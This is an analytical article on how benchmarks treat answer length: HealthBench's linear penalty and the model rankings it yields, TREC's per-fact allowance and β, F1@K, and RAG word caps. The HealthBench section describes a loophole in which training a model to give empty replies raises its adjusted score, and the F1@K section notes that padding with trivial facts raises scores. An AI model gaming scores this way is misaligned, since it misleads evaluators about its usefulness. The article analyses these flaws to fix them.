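*WildBench* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and is part of HELM, a larger index. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page, which collects results for 71 models and other test subjects, lists the benchmark as not saturated. LLM Stats' *Wild Bench* page ranks Mistral Large 3 first with 68.5%, but the much smaller Ministral 3 14B has the same score.

Researchers often use WildBench to test training methods for small open models, and they often change the setup. *SPARD* (2026) reports WB-Reward with GPT-4o as the judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash and checks the results with GPT-4.1. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) reports scores by task category as well as an overall score. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the three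 baselines with a single GPT-4 reference. The paper specifies length control for AlpacaEval and style control for Arena-Hard, but the only safeguard it mentions against judge shortcuts on WildBench is the checklists.

The choice of judge can change the conclusion as well as the score. Lin and colleagues had found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar rankings, and recommended using only one judge to save money. *SARL* (2026) regraded the same WildBench answers with three newer judges. The paper's training method raised a small Qwen model's score by 9.1 points with GPT-4o as judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6-sol and 1.8 with Claude-5-sonnet. DPO, the older method, raised the score by 0.4 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 8.0 with Claude-5-sonnet.

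K = 500 may also be out of date. Most models on the 2024 leaderboard averaged between 2,500 and 3,700 characters. The Qwen model in *SARL* averaged 6,733 on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts before the extra training, so a difference of 500 characters would be a much smaller share of its average answer.

WB-Score does not correct for length, which makes some reported improvements hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on conversations in which users had been dissatisfied, and its WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval, the same model's raw win rate rose by 12.1 points, but its length-corrected rate rose by only 1.8, so most of the raw gain evidently came with longer answers. Some of the WildBench gain may have too, but WB-Score can't measure how much.

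## HealthBench: points deducted for every 500 characters

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer questions about health. A judge model marks each reply against a rubric, and long replies tend to get more points, whether or not a patient or doctor would want to read them. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI corrects for this by deducting a fixed number of points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same number for every 500 below.

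### Rubrics written by physicians

Each item is a conversation, and the model has to reply to the user's last message. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the criteria include facts that the reply should mention and technical jargon that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score compares the points earned with the most that any reply could earn:

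raw score = 100 × points for the criteria met / maximum possible points

Some criteria carry negative points, for things a good reply would not contain. In the earlier example of a child's fever, the rubric gives five points for the warning signs and three for when to see a doctor. Suppose it also gives four for asking the child's age and takes away eight for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The maximum is then 12 points. A reply that names the warning signs and explains when to see a doctor earns 8 points, or 67%. If it also asks the child's age, it scores 100%. Recommending aspirin as well would lower that score to 33%.

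A longer reply has more chances to meet the positive criteria. It also has more chances to make a mistake that loses many points, but for a model that seldom gives dangerous advice, extra text is mostly a chance to gain points with little risk. This effect differs from the length bias that padding tests measure, because longer replies would still tend to score higher even if GPT-4.1 judged every criterion correctly and had no preference for long text. Repeating the same advice would gain nothing, but adding six more precautions might raise the score if the rubric mentions one of them.

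OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives much the same reason for the penalty and adds that unnecessary length makes answers less useful to patients and clinicians.

OpenAI reports four versions of the test. HealthBench is the original, from May 2025, and HealthBench Hard is a selection of its harder conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional is newer and is built around clinicians' work.

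### The adjustment

With r as the number of points per 500 characters and L as the average length of a model's replies, the rule is

adjusted score = raw score − r × (L − 2,000) / 500

Only the final reply counts towards L, so a model can reason at any length before answering. The prompts don't tell the models about the penalty. The rate differs between the four versions:

| Version | Points per 500 characters | Change at 4,000 characters | Change at 1,000 characters |
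|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −5.9 | +2.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −12.0 | +6.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −15.7 | +7.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 4,222 characters on HealthBench, which is 4.44 steps of 500 characters above the reference length. It therefore loses 13.3 points, and its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters, about half a step below the reference length, so it gains 1.4 points.

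The length penalty is fairly small compared with the value of a single criterion. If a rubric has 40 positive points, meeting a five-point criterion adds 12.5 points to the score, which on HealthBench offsets the penalty for about 2,100 characters. A one-point criterion offsets the penalty for about 420. A model therefore gains nothing by leaving out something important to save space, but it loses points by writing a long paragraph about something minor.

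The reference length of 2,000 characters has no effect on the order of the models. Changing it to 3,000 would raise every HealthBench score by the same 5.98 points. Only the rate matters, because the rule adds points for shorter replies at the same rate as it deducts them for longer ones. If OpenAI deducted points above 2,000 characters but gave no bonus below, the reference length would matter a good deal.

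### What happens to the order

The table combines eight models from the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) with three from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Four models appear in both cards with identical scores, so combining the results is reasonable. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Terra and Luna were cheaper versions. In the GPT-6 family, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a cheaper alternative.

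| Model | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
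| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.1 | 977 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 1,573 | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.0 | 1,255 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 2,119 | 60.8 |

Among the eight models in the July card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score on HealthBench and the lowest adjusted score. GPT-5 has the highest adjusted score, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to joint second. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.1 loses 16 points and drops from second to last, while GPT-5 is first before and after the adjustment. On Consensus, the penalty is tiny, every model scores about 95, and GPT-5.4 ranks first with or without it.

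On HealthBench Professional, the penalty doesn't change the order of the eight models. This is partly because the rate is lower than on HealthBench, but mainly because the better models didn't write longer replies. Across the eight models, the correlation between length and raw score is 0.88 on HealthBench and −0.49 on Professional, where GPT-5.1 wrote the longest replies and scored worst.

The Professional ranking offers a rough check on whether the penalty improves the HealthBench ranking. OpenAI considers Professional the more informative test because gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on the company's other internal evaluations. The raw HealthBench order is nearly the reverse of the Professional order, with a rank correlation of −0.76 over the eight models. After the adjustment, the correlation is 0.40. Much of the increase comes from moving GPT-5.1 to the bottom. Without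 that model, the correlation rises from −0.64 to only 0.09. So the penalty removes a sharp conflict between the two rankings but doesn't make them agree. The sample is also small, and its models are closely related because all eight come from one company.

### Break-even penalties

Because OpenAI publishes the raw scores and the lengths, anyone can work out the break-even penalty for a pair of models. If model i has the higher raw score and the longer replies,

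break-even rate = 500 × (raw_i − raw_j) / (L_i − L_j)

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 on HealthBench this is 500 × 1.1 / 1,318, or 0.42 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.1 wrote 45% more than GPT-5 for one extra point, so even a seventh of the actual penalty is enough to put GPT-5 ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass GPT-5 at a rate of 3.3, slightly above the 2.99 that OpenAI uses. Adding the three GPT-6 models gives four possible leaders:

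| Points per 500 characters on HealthBench | First place |
|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | GPT-5.1 |
| 0.42 to 2.71 | GPT-5 |
| 2.71 to 6.26 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Above 6.26 | GPT-6 Sol |

Almost any serious penalty would make GPT-5.1 fall in the ranking, but Astra's first place is much less secure. Astra's raw score of 56.9 is only the sixth highest of the 11, and it would tie with GPT-5 if the penalty were about a tenth smaller. Its first place also depends on the bonus for short replies. If the average scores earned no bonus for lengths below 2,000 characters, Astra would stay at 56.9 and GPT-5 would lead with 57.7.

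A lead of 0.6 points is probably weak evidence that one model is better. OpenAI writes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the differences between their scores increasingly reflect chance and imperfect grading.

On Professional, Astra has the highest raw score and gives shorter replies than any of the eight models in the July card, so no length penalty could put one of them ahead of it. The order among those eight would stay the same until the penalty reached about 2.3 points per 500 characters, when GPT-5.2 would pass GPT-5.

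GPT-6 Sol, one of the two cheaper GPT-6 models, has only the sixth-highest raw score on Professional, behind GPT-5.6 Luna, but it ties for second once its short replies earn a bonus. It passes GPT-5.6 Sol at a rate of 1.39 points per 500 characters, and OpenAI uses 1.47. At 2.70 it would also pass Astra. If OpenAI had used its HealthBench rate of 2.99 for Professional, GPT-6 Sol would come first with 62.1 points to Astra's 61.1, so setting a separate rate for each test changes which model ranks first.

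### Gains that exist only after the adjustment

The penalty can also determine whether a new model scores higher than its predecessor. The table shows the change in score between models called Sol and their predecessors.

| Comparison | Test | Raw change | Adjusted change | Break-even rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | −2.8 | +0.5 | 2.55 | 2.99 |
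| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | −2.7 | +1.6 | 2.51 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional | +6.9 | +8.7 | none | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | HealthBench | −8.5 | −3.8 | 5.40 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | Hard | −9.0 | −3.0 | 5.79 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | Professional | −4.6 | +0.3 | 1.39 | 1.47 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's results as an improvement over GPT-5.5 on both Professional and Hard. The improvement on Professional is large with or without the length penalty. On Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the physicians' criteria before the penalty, and it comes out ahead only because its replies were 1,751 characters long instead of 2,289. The shorter replies may well be better for most people. But for anyone who would deduct less than about 2.5 points per 500 characters, the model got slightly worse on the hardest questions.

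The adjustment also turns GPT-6 Sol's loss of 4.6 points on Professional into a gain of 0.3. OpenAI correctly says that the model maintained or improved its adjusted performance there. The July card already used the rate of 1.47, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, so it would be unfair to suspect the company of choosing the rate to get this result. The card also prints the raw score and length next to every adjusted score. But a reader who looks only at the headline adjusted score won't notice that the model covers less of what the clinicians listed in their rubrics.

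### Where a straight line fits badly

The rule deducts the same number of points for every 500 characters, however long the reply already is. But text seems to add much more to the score at the start of a reply than at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 787 characters more than GPT-6 Sol on HealthBench and scored 8.5 points higher, which is 5.4 points per 500 characters. For the two Luna models the figure is 4.0. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which wrote far more, it is 0.42. These models differ in more than length, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the decline is what one would expect if the most important points come first. Dubois and colleagues made the same assumption when they gave AlpacaEval's length correction a curve that flattens out.

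OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at their default settings, wrote answers shorter than the range of lengths it had used to calibrate the HealthBench penalties. The models covered fewer of the details in the rubrics, and the bonus for short answers didn't make up for the lost points. If the 5.4 figure is roughly right, GPT-6 Sol would get a higher adjusted HealthBench score by writing more, because each extra 500 characters would earn about five points and lose three to the penalty. The ranking therefore reflects both the model and its default verbosity setting, which OpenAI could change without changing the model's medical knowledge.

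A straight-line penalty makes sense if it is meant to account for the reader's time, because the tenth paragraph takes as long to read as the first. If it is meant to cancel the advantage that long replies have under a rubric, a curve would be more accurate, and GPT-5.1 would lose far fewer than 13 points.

The rates seem to fit the first aim better, which is to match how strongly each score responds to length. The rate on Hard is almost 20 times the rate on Consensus, even though a doctor's time is worth the same on every version of the test. However, a point is also worth more on Consensus, where the raw scores of the eight July models lie within two points of one another.

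HealthBench's rate, like WildBench's K, is the same for every question. A 4,000-character comparison of two cancer treatments would lose 12 points even if it needed every character, while a 1,000-character reply, mostly padding, about whether to take a tablet with food would gain six.

This distorts the ranking less than it might seem to, because all the models answer the same questions, so a set with many demanding questions lowers every thorough model's score. But two models that each average 2,000 characters get the same adjustment of zero, even if one writes 500 characters for easy questions and 3,500 for hard ones while the other writes 2,000 for everything. The first model can get credit for its better judgement only through its rubric scores.

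HealthBench's criteria may already account for length. HTN lists communication quality, including response length and level of detail, among the things HealthBench assesses. If a physician wrote a criterion such as "gives a brief answer", length is already part of the raw score, and the adjustment deducts points for the same excess again. Similarly, the 2026 judge models marked padding down even without a length penalty.

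### A bonus for saying nothing

Neither card mentions a limit on the bonus for short replies, and the published figures show no sign of one. The formula reproduces every adjusted score in the two cards to within a tenth of a point. GPT-6 Sol, for example, averaged 977 characters on HealthBench and received its full bonus of 6.1 points. If no limit applies to even shorter replies, an empty reply would gain 12 points on HealthBench, 15.7 on Hard and 5.9 on Professional.

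A model that said nothing would still come last by a wide margin, but a developer could raise a model's adjusted score by training it to give no answer to the questions it is likely to answer badly. On Hard, a 2,000-character reply that earns fewer than 15.7 raw points scores lower after the adjustment than an empty one, and a 3,000-character reply needs 23.5 points to match an empty one. The models in the two cards average between 22 and 42 raw points on Hard, so a fair number of individual replies presumably fall below those thresholds. Dubois and colleagues found that a similar trick, cutting every poor answer to a few characters, inflated the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

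There is no sign in OpenAI's results that it has done this. The weakness matters because HealthBench is public and a model could score best on some of its medical questions by staying silent. A simple remedy would be to stop the bonus at a minimum length, perhaps 1,000 characters, or to award it only when a reply meets the most important criteria in its rubric.

### Corrections and comparisons with other companies

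On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The software company Vellum had reported Astra's original adjusted score on Professional as 63.4, so the correction added 1.3 points. Astra ranked first on Professional both before and after the correction. But 1.3 points is more than twice its lead over GPT-5 on the original HealthBench, so a similar error could change which model ranks first when scores are close.

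OpenAI has kept HealthBench in later reports. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an update from early October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Each has a section on HealthBench and another on a test called MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI built the benchmark, set the penalty and developed all 11 models in the main table. Within that table, the choice of rate only affects which OpenAI model looks best. The choice is more sensitive when the comparison includes competitors, because it can change whether an OpenAI model beats a rival's. Vellum lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 on Professional after the adjustment, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. If the two models' average replies differ by 500 characters, changing the rate by 0.4 points per 500 characters in the right direction would bring them level, and a slightly larger change would reverse their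 order.

The successor to Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, has an adjusted score of 56.6, which is 4.3 points lower. It might give worse medical answers, or it might give equally good ones that are about 1,460 characters longer, which would account for the drop at 1.47 points per 500 characters. The difference matters to a hospital choosing between the models, because in the second case an instruction to be brief might recover most of the lost points.

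## TREC and F1@K: a length allowance for each fact

HealthBench deducts points for length at the same rate however much useful information a reply contains. A much older scoring method, from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), allows more length for answers with more relevant facts. TREC is an annual evaluation of search and question-answering systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003 it added definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" A good answer to such a question is a collection of facts, and TREC allowed 100 characters for each relevant fact an answer contained.

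### Vital facts, acceptable facts and the allowance

In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Ellen Voorhees (2003) describes a pilot with eight systems and 25 questions. For each question, a NIST assessor listed the relevant facts, which TREC calls nuggets, and marked the ones that any good definition must contain as "vital". The rest were "acceptable", meaning worth including but not required. The assessor then checked which facts each answer contained, counting a repeated fact only once.

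recall = vital facts found / vital facts on the list

Recall can't be the whole score, because a system could get full marks by returning the entire document collection. The usual counterweight is precision, here the share of an answer's facts that are relevant. But assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. (How many are there in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'"?) Voorhees therefore used length, not counting spaces, as a crude substitute:

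allowance = 100 × (vital facts found + acceptable facts found)

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise allowance / length

One answer about the actor Christopher Reeve contained two of the three vital facts and one acceptable fact, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The acceptable fact did not raise recall, but it added 100 characters to the allowance, so including it brought no length penalty if the system stated it in 100 characters or fewer. An answer shorter than its allowance earns no bonus, and an empty answer scores zero.

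### The parameter β

The final score, F, combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has β² times the weight of precision. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and described this as making recall five times as important as precision, but the ratio of the weights is 25 to 1.

Suppose a question has four vital facts. A long answer contains three of them and one acceptable fact in 800 characters, so its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 400/800, or 0.5. A short answer contains two vital facts in 200 characters, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1.

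| β | Weight of recall | Long answer | Short answer | Length at which the long answer would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.51 | 7,067 characters |
| 3 | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 2,800 characters |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 667 characters |

The ranking of the two answers changes at a β of about 1.2. At a β of 5, the long answer would score higher until it reached nearly 18 times its allowance, so the length penalty hardly matters.

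Voorhees calls the β value of 5 arbitrary, but it matched the assessors' preferences in the pilot. The assessors had also marked each answer for content and organisation, with much more emphasis on content. They liked system F best and system A second, even though their answers averaged 936 and 1,121 characters. The formula ranked the same two systems highest. With a lower β, system G, which averaged only 165 characters, rose from fourth place to first, although the assessors who wrote the questions had ranked it sixth. System B, which gave the longest answers, fell from sixth to last.

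The full evaluation later in 2003 made β = 5 look much worse. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a crude baseline they submitted alongside their real systems. It copied sentences that mentioned the subject, skipped those that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped at about 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, against a median of 0.19, and beat every other group's runs. The best real system, also theirs, scored 0.555. They suggest that either the field was immature or the long answers had "fooled" the formula.

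The arithmetic supports the second explanation. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that the 2003 questions had an average of 8.3 listed facts. An answer that found all of them would have an allowance of 830 characters. If it ran to 4,000 characters, its precision would be 0.21, but it would still score 0.87 with β at 5. The score would fall to 0.72 with β at 3 and 0.34 with β at 1.

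According to Lin and Demner-Fushman, TREC concluded that a β of 5 favoured recall too heavily and lowered it to 3 for 2004 and 2005. Length counts for more with the lower value, but recall still has 90% of the weight, and the long answer in the example still scores clearly higher.

Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, recalculated the 2003 results for a range of β values. Their system had scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, far behind the winner's 0.555 with 2,059. With β at 1, the two were almost level, and their system was well ahead of the crude baseline. They had an obvious interest in this result, but their wider argument is sound. They hold that no single value of β is correct for every reader, because a student writing a term paper wants every fact while someone reading on a handheld device wants a few.

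### Problems with the list of facts

A length allowance for each fact is fairer than a fixed penalty for questions that require many facts, but it depends on the assessors listing the right facts. They left out that simple formulas can describe fractals, which Hildebrandt and colleagues consider one of the most important characteristics of fractals. An answer that included this fact got no credit for it, and the extra words counted as padding.

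Every fact also gets the same allowance of 100 characters. For a question about the Cassini space probe, one fact on the list was "seven year journey", which takes only a few words. Another covered the protests, the risk of launch failure and the danger from plutonium, and a system that explained it properly could easily exceed 100 characters.

Whether the assessor labels a fact vital or merely acceptable can matter more than the answer's length. For the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, the assessor labeled its presence in 50 countries vital, but not the location of its headquarters. An answer with every acceptable fact and no vital ones scores zero. Questions had only about four vital facts on average, so a single judgment could change a score a lot. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted the same answers three times, and their answer about Alger Hiss scored 0.671 once and zero twice.

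Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but Voorhees estimated that with 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by about 0.1 for the gap to be reliable. A change of that size could have moved Hildebrandt's system from eighth place to fifth or eleventh.

The definition score was only one component of a composite. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives that year's formula:

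final score = 0.5 × factoid accuracy + 0.25 × list score + 0.25 × definition score

The components treated extra text differently. A system got no credit on a factoid question if it returned anything more than the one short answer. Scores on list questions gave precision and recall equal weight. Only the definition questions used the character allowance, so raising the definition score by 0.1 through better use of space added only 0.025 to the overall score.

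### F1@K: one target number instead of a list

Writing a list of facts for every question is slow. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a single target number, K, for LongFact, a benchmark of factual accuracy in long answers. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, an automatic grader called SAFE checks the answers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google Search. If an answer has S supported facts and N unsupported ones,

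precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported facts scores zero. K is the number of facts a reader wants, and supported facts beyond K do not increase recall.

The ranking can depend on the choice of K. Suppose a typical answer from the wordy model A has 80 supported facts and 20 unsupported ones, while model B's has 40 and 4, and the brief model C's has 20 and none.

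| K | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | C |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.67 | B |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.40 | A |

C leads until K reaches 22, B leads from there to 46, and A leads above that.

Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178. Among the models of early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both, with 95.0 and 66.4 out of 100. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. These averages imply that Haiku gave roughly 39 supported facts per answer and GPT-4 Turbo about 92. Haiku would probably have ranked above GPT-4 Turbo with K at 39 or below, but both of the researchers' values favoured the model that wrote more.

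F1@K limits the reward for length but doesn't penalise length itself. Repetition and empty phrases don't lower the score, because they add no facts to check. Padding with easy facts can raise it. At K = 64, an answer with 64 supported facts and 16 unsupported ones scores 0.89. Adding 80 true but trivial facts about the subject raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 and its score to 0.95. Under the TREC rule, the same padding would lower the score unless the facts were on the assessor's list.

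Using the same K for every question also penalizes complete answers when there are few facts worth stating. If there are only 20 such facts about a small village, an accurate answer that includes them all scores just 0.48 at K = 64, and a model could raise its score by adding trivia.

### Word caps in recent TREC evaluations

TREC's recent evaluations of long answers cap the answer's length instead of using K or a penalty per character. They test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. The TREC RAG Track (2024) set a maximum of 400 words, and the TREC RAG Track (2025) kept it. Another 2025 track, DRAGUN, asked for 250-word reports to help readers judge whether a news story is trustworthy, according to its organisers, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists the RAG track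 again but gives no word limit, because the organisers were still settling the details of the tasks.

TREC still uses the category of vital facts from 2003. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) score each answer by the share of vital facts it fully covers. Because answer length is capped, recall no longer has to be balanced by a length-based precision score, and the organisers don't have to choose β. But a system gets no credit for covering the same facts in 150 words instead of 400, so there is an incentive to use the whole allowance.

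A cap also forces a system to prioritize. One 2025 request, about the impact of sport on society, had nine parts, ranging from athletes' pay to the effect of equipment on a sport's popularity. With a 400-word cap, an answer that covered them all had about 44 words for each. The same cap would be generous for a request with two parts, so a uniform cap has the same weakness as a uniform K.

The length limit can change which system ranks first. In RAGTIME, a track on writing reports from multilingual news, the organisers gave systems the same requests with limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters. Most runs exceeded the limit, and the organisers cut off the excess before scoring, so a report could lose an important point placed at the end. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, report an F1 score that resembles F1@K but uses human-written lists of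 questions instead of K. Precision is the share of sentences that their cited sources support, and recall is the share of the listed questions that the report answers with proper support. An automatic grader scored reports on these measures at both lengths.

| System | F1 at 2,000 characters | Place | F1 at 10,000 characters | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c | 0.577 | 1 | 0.647 | 3 |
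| extractive_rag | 0.562 | 2 | 0.562 | 29 |
| genaius-question | 0.513 | 15 | 0.678 | 2 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.508 | 17 (tied) | 0.694 | 1 |

The organisers' baseline, extractive_rag, shows the effect most clearly. Its reports averaged 1,319 characters under both limits and its score didn't change, but it fell 27 places under the longer limit because other systems used the extra space to answer more of the questions. Human assessors, who judged only the short reports, ranked it first.

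Some of the other changes in rank may be noise. The rank correlation between the two length limits was 0.60, about the same as the correlation between the automatic grader and the human assessors on the short reports alone (0.62). Lawrie and colleagues therefore caution that errors by the automatic grader could explain the difference between the two rankings. That explanation is less plausible for extractive_rag, whose score stayed the same while most other systems' scores rose.

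## Three benchmarks that penalise only unneeded text

TREC's allowance of 100 characters per fact is only an estimate of how much text an answer needs. Three recent benchmarks are designed to measure the unneeded text directly. One uses a judge model to spot padding, another uses very short reference answers, and the third uses questions so easy that a model shouldn't need long reasoning to answer them.

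### Engineering problems and a judge for verbosity

*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 696 university engineering problems. The models had to set out each solution in eight stages, from describing the problem to stating the final answer. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started each stage at 10 points and deducted 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on its severity.

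Later stages also lose points for earlier mistakes. The scoring program multiplies each stage's score by the average score of the stages it depends on, as a share of 10. If the equations score 5 and the reasoning scores 10, flawless arithmetic gets 7.5. The program then averages the eight results and subtracts 2 points for every missing stage, which gives a base score. Three checks on the whole solution reduce it further:

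final score = base score × (1 − coverage penalty) × (1 − verbosity penalty) × s

Here s is 0.9 if the result is physically impossible, such as a temperature below absolute zero, and 1 otherwise. The judge also gives the solution two marks from 0 to 10. The coverage mark depends on whether it answers every part of the question, and the verbosity mark is 10 if there is no padding. Both turn into penalties in the same way:

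penalty = min(0.5, (10 − mark) / 10)

Each lost point therefore takes off 10%, up to half. A solution with a base score of 8, full coverage and a verbosity mark of 6 scores 4.8. If its coverage mark were also 6, it would score 2.9.

In practice the verbosity penalty is coarser than the formula suggests. The judge is told to deduct 2, 4, 7 or 10 points for each fault, so the only possible penalties are 0, 20, 40 and 50%. A few conversational phrases reduce the entire score by a fifth. In an example from the judge's instructions, a correct calculation loses 7 points, which halves the score, because the answer includes phrases such as "incredibly vital" and explains basic terms.

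A solution loses the same 50% if it leaves out one of the main quantities in the question. A physically impossible result loses only 10% at this step, although it also lowers the mark for the final answer. These proportions are hard to defend, since most engineers would rather read a wordy solution than a physically impossible one.

### Proportional penalties and fixed deductions

A proportional penalty takes more points from a good solution than from a bad one, while a fixed deduction takes the same from both. The table compares a 20% penalty with a one-point deduction for two invented pairs of solutions.

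| Solution | Before the penalty | 20% penalty | One-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and wordy | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Strong and concise | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Weak and wordy | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Weak and concise | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With the 20% penalty, the concise solution wins the strong pair and the wordy one wins the weak pair. The one-point deduction reverses both results. A wordy solution stays ahead under the 20% penalty only if its original score was more than 25% higher than the concise one's, and under the one-point deduction only if it was more than a point higher.

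A proportional penalty has one clear advantage over HealthBench's rule. It can't reward silence, because an empty solution starts at zero and stays there.

The score also depends on which solutions a model pads. Suppose a model scores 9 on one problem and 1 on another, an average of 5. If it pads the good solution and loses half of those points, its average falls to 2.75. If the same amount of padding is in the bad solution instead, the average is 4.75. A model that pads only its bad solutions therefore loses almost nothing. That may be reasonable if the aim is to reward useful solutions, since making a wrong solution concise doesn't make it useful, but it makes the score a poor measure of how wordy a model generally is.

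The size of the smallest penalty matters too. Model A, the wordy one in the earlier example, led B by 76.7 to 76.0, so a penalty of 0.9% would bring them level. The smallest penalty this judge can impose is more than 20 times as large. If the judge wrongly found a minor fault in A's answers, A would lose 15 points, compared with 6 under the example's fixed deduction, a crude rule based on length alone.

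### Did the penalties change the ranking?

Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the three checks, and in all five engineering subjects. But the experiment compared only two models, so it could show little about rankings.

| Model | Without the three checks | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.75 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.35 | 1.67 |

The checks lowered Gemini's score by 40% and Qwen's by 29%, which halved the gap between them. Wasiq and colleagues removed all three checks together, so the verbosity penalty's share of each drop is unknown. Gemini may have written more padding or left more questions incomplete. The prompt told both models to be concise, so the verbosity mark partly measures how well they follow instructions.

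The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Qwen3-VL-32B was the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.42. The other judge ranked the two models in the same order, but its score for the worse model was well above Qwen3-VL-32B's score for the better one.

Wasiq and colleagues checked the judge against nine engineering students, who each reviewed four solutions and so produced 36 ratings of the verbosity mark. The reported correlation is 0.983, but this is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the students saw the judge's mark and said whether it was too high or too low. The researchers then moved the judge's mark up or down by at most 2 points to create a "human" mark. If the judge's marks were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the students had answered at random, the correlation would still have been about 0.92.

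The average correction, which is more informative, was 0.94 points for verbosity, compared with 0.36 for coverage and 0.39 for the check on physical possibility. The students therefore disagreed with the judge most about verbosity, by an amount worth about 9% of a solution's final score. The corrections probably tended in one direction, because random ones would have lowered the correlation more. A judge that is equally harsh on every model would have little effect on a ranking, but we can't tell from 36 ratings of one model's solutions whether this judge is equally harsh.

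### YapBench: characters beyond a minimal answer

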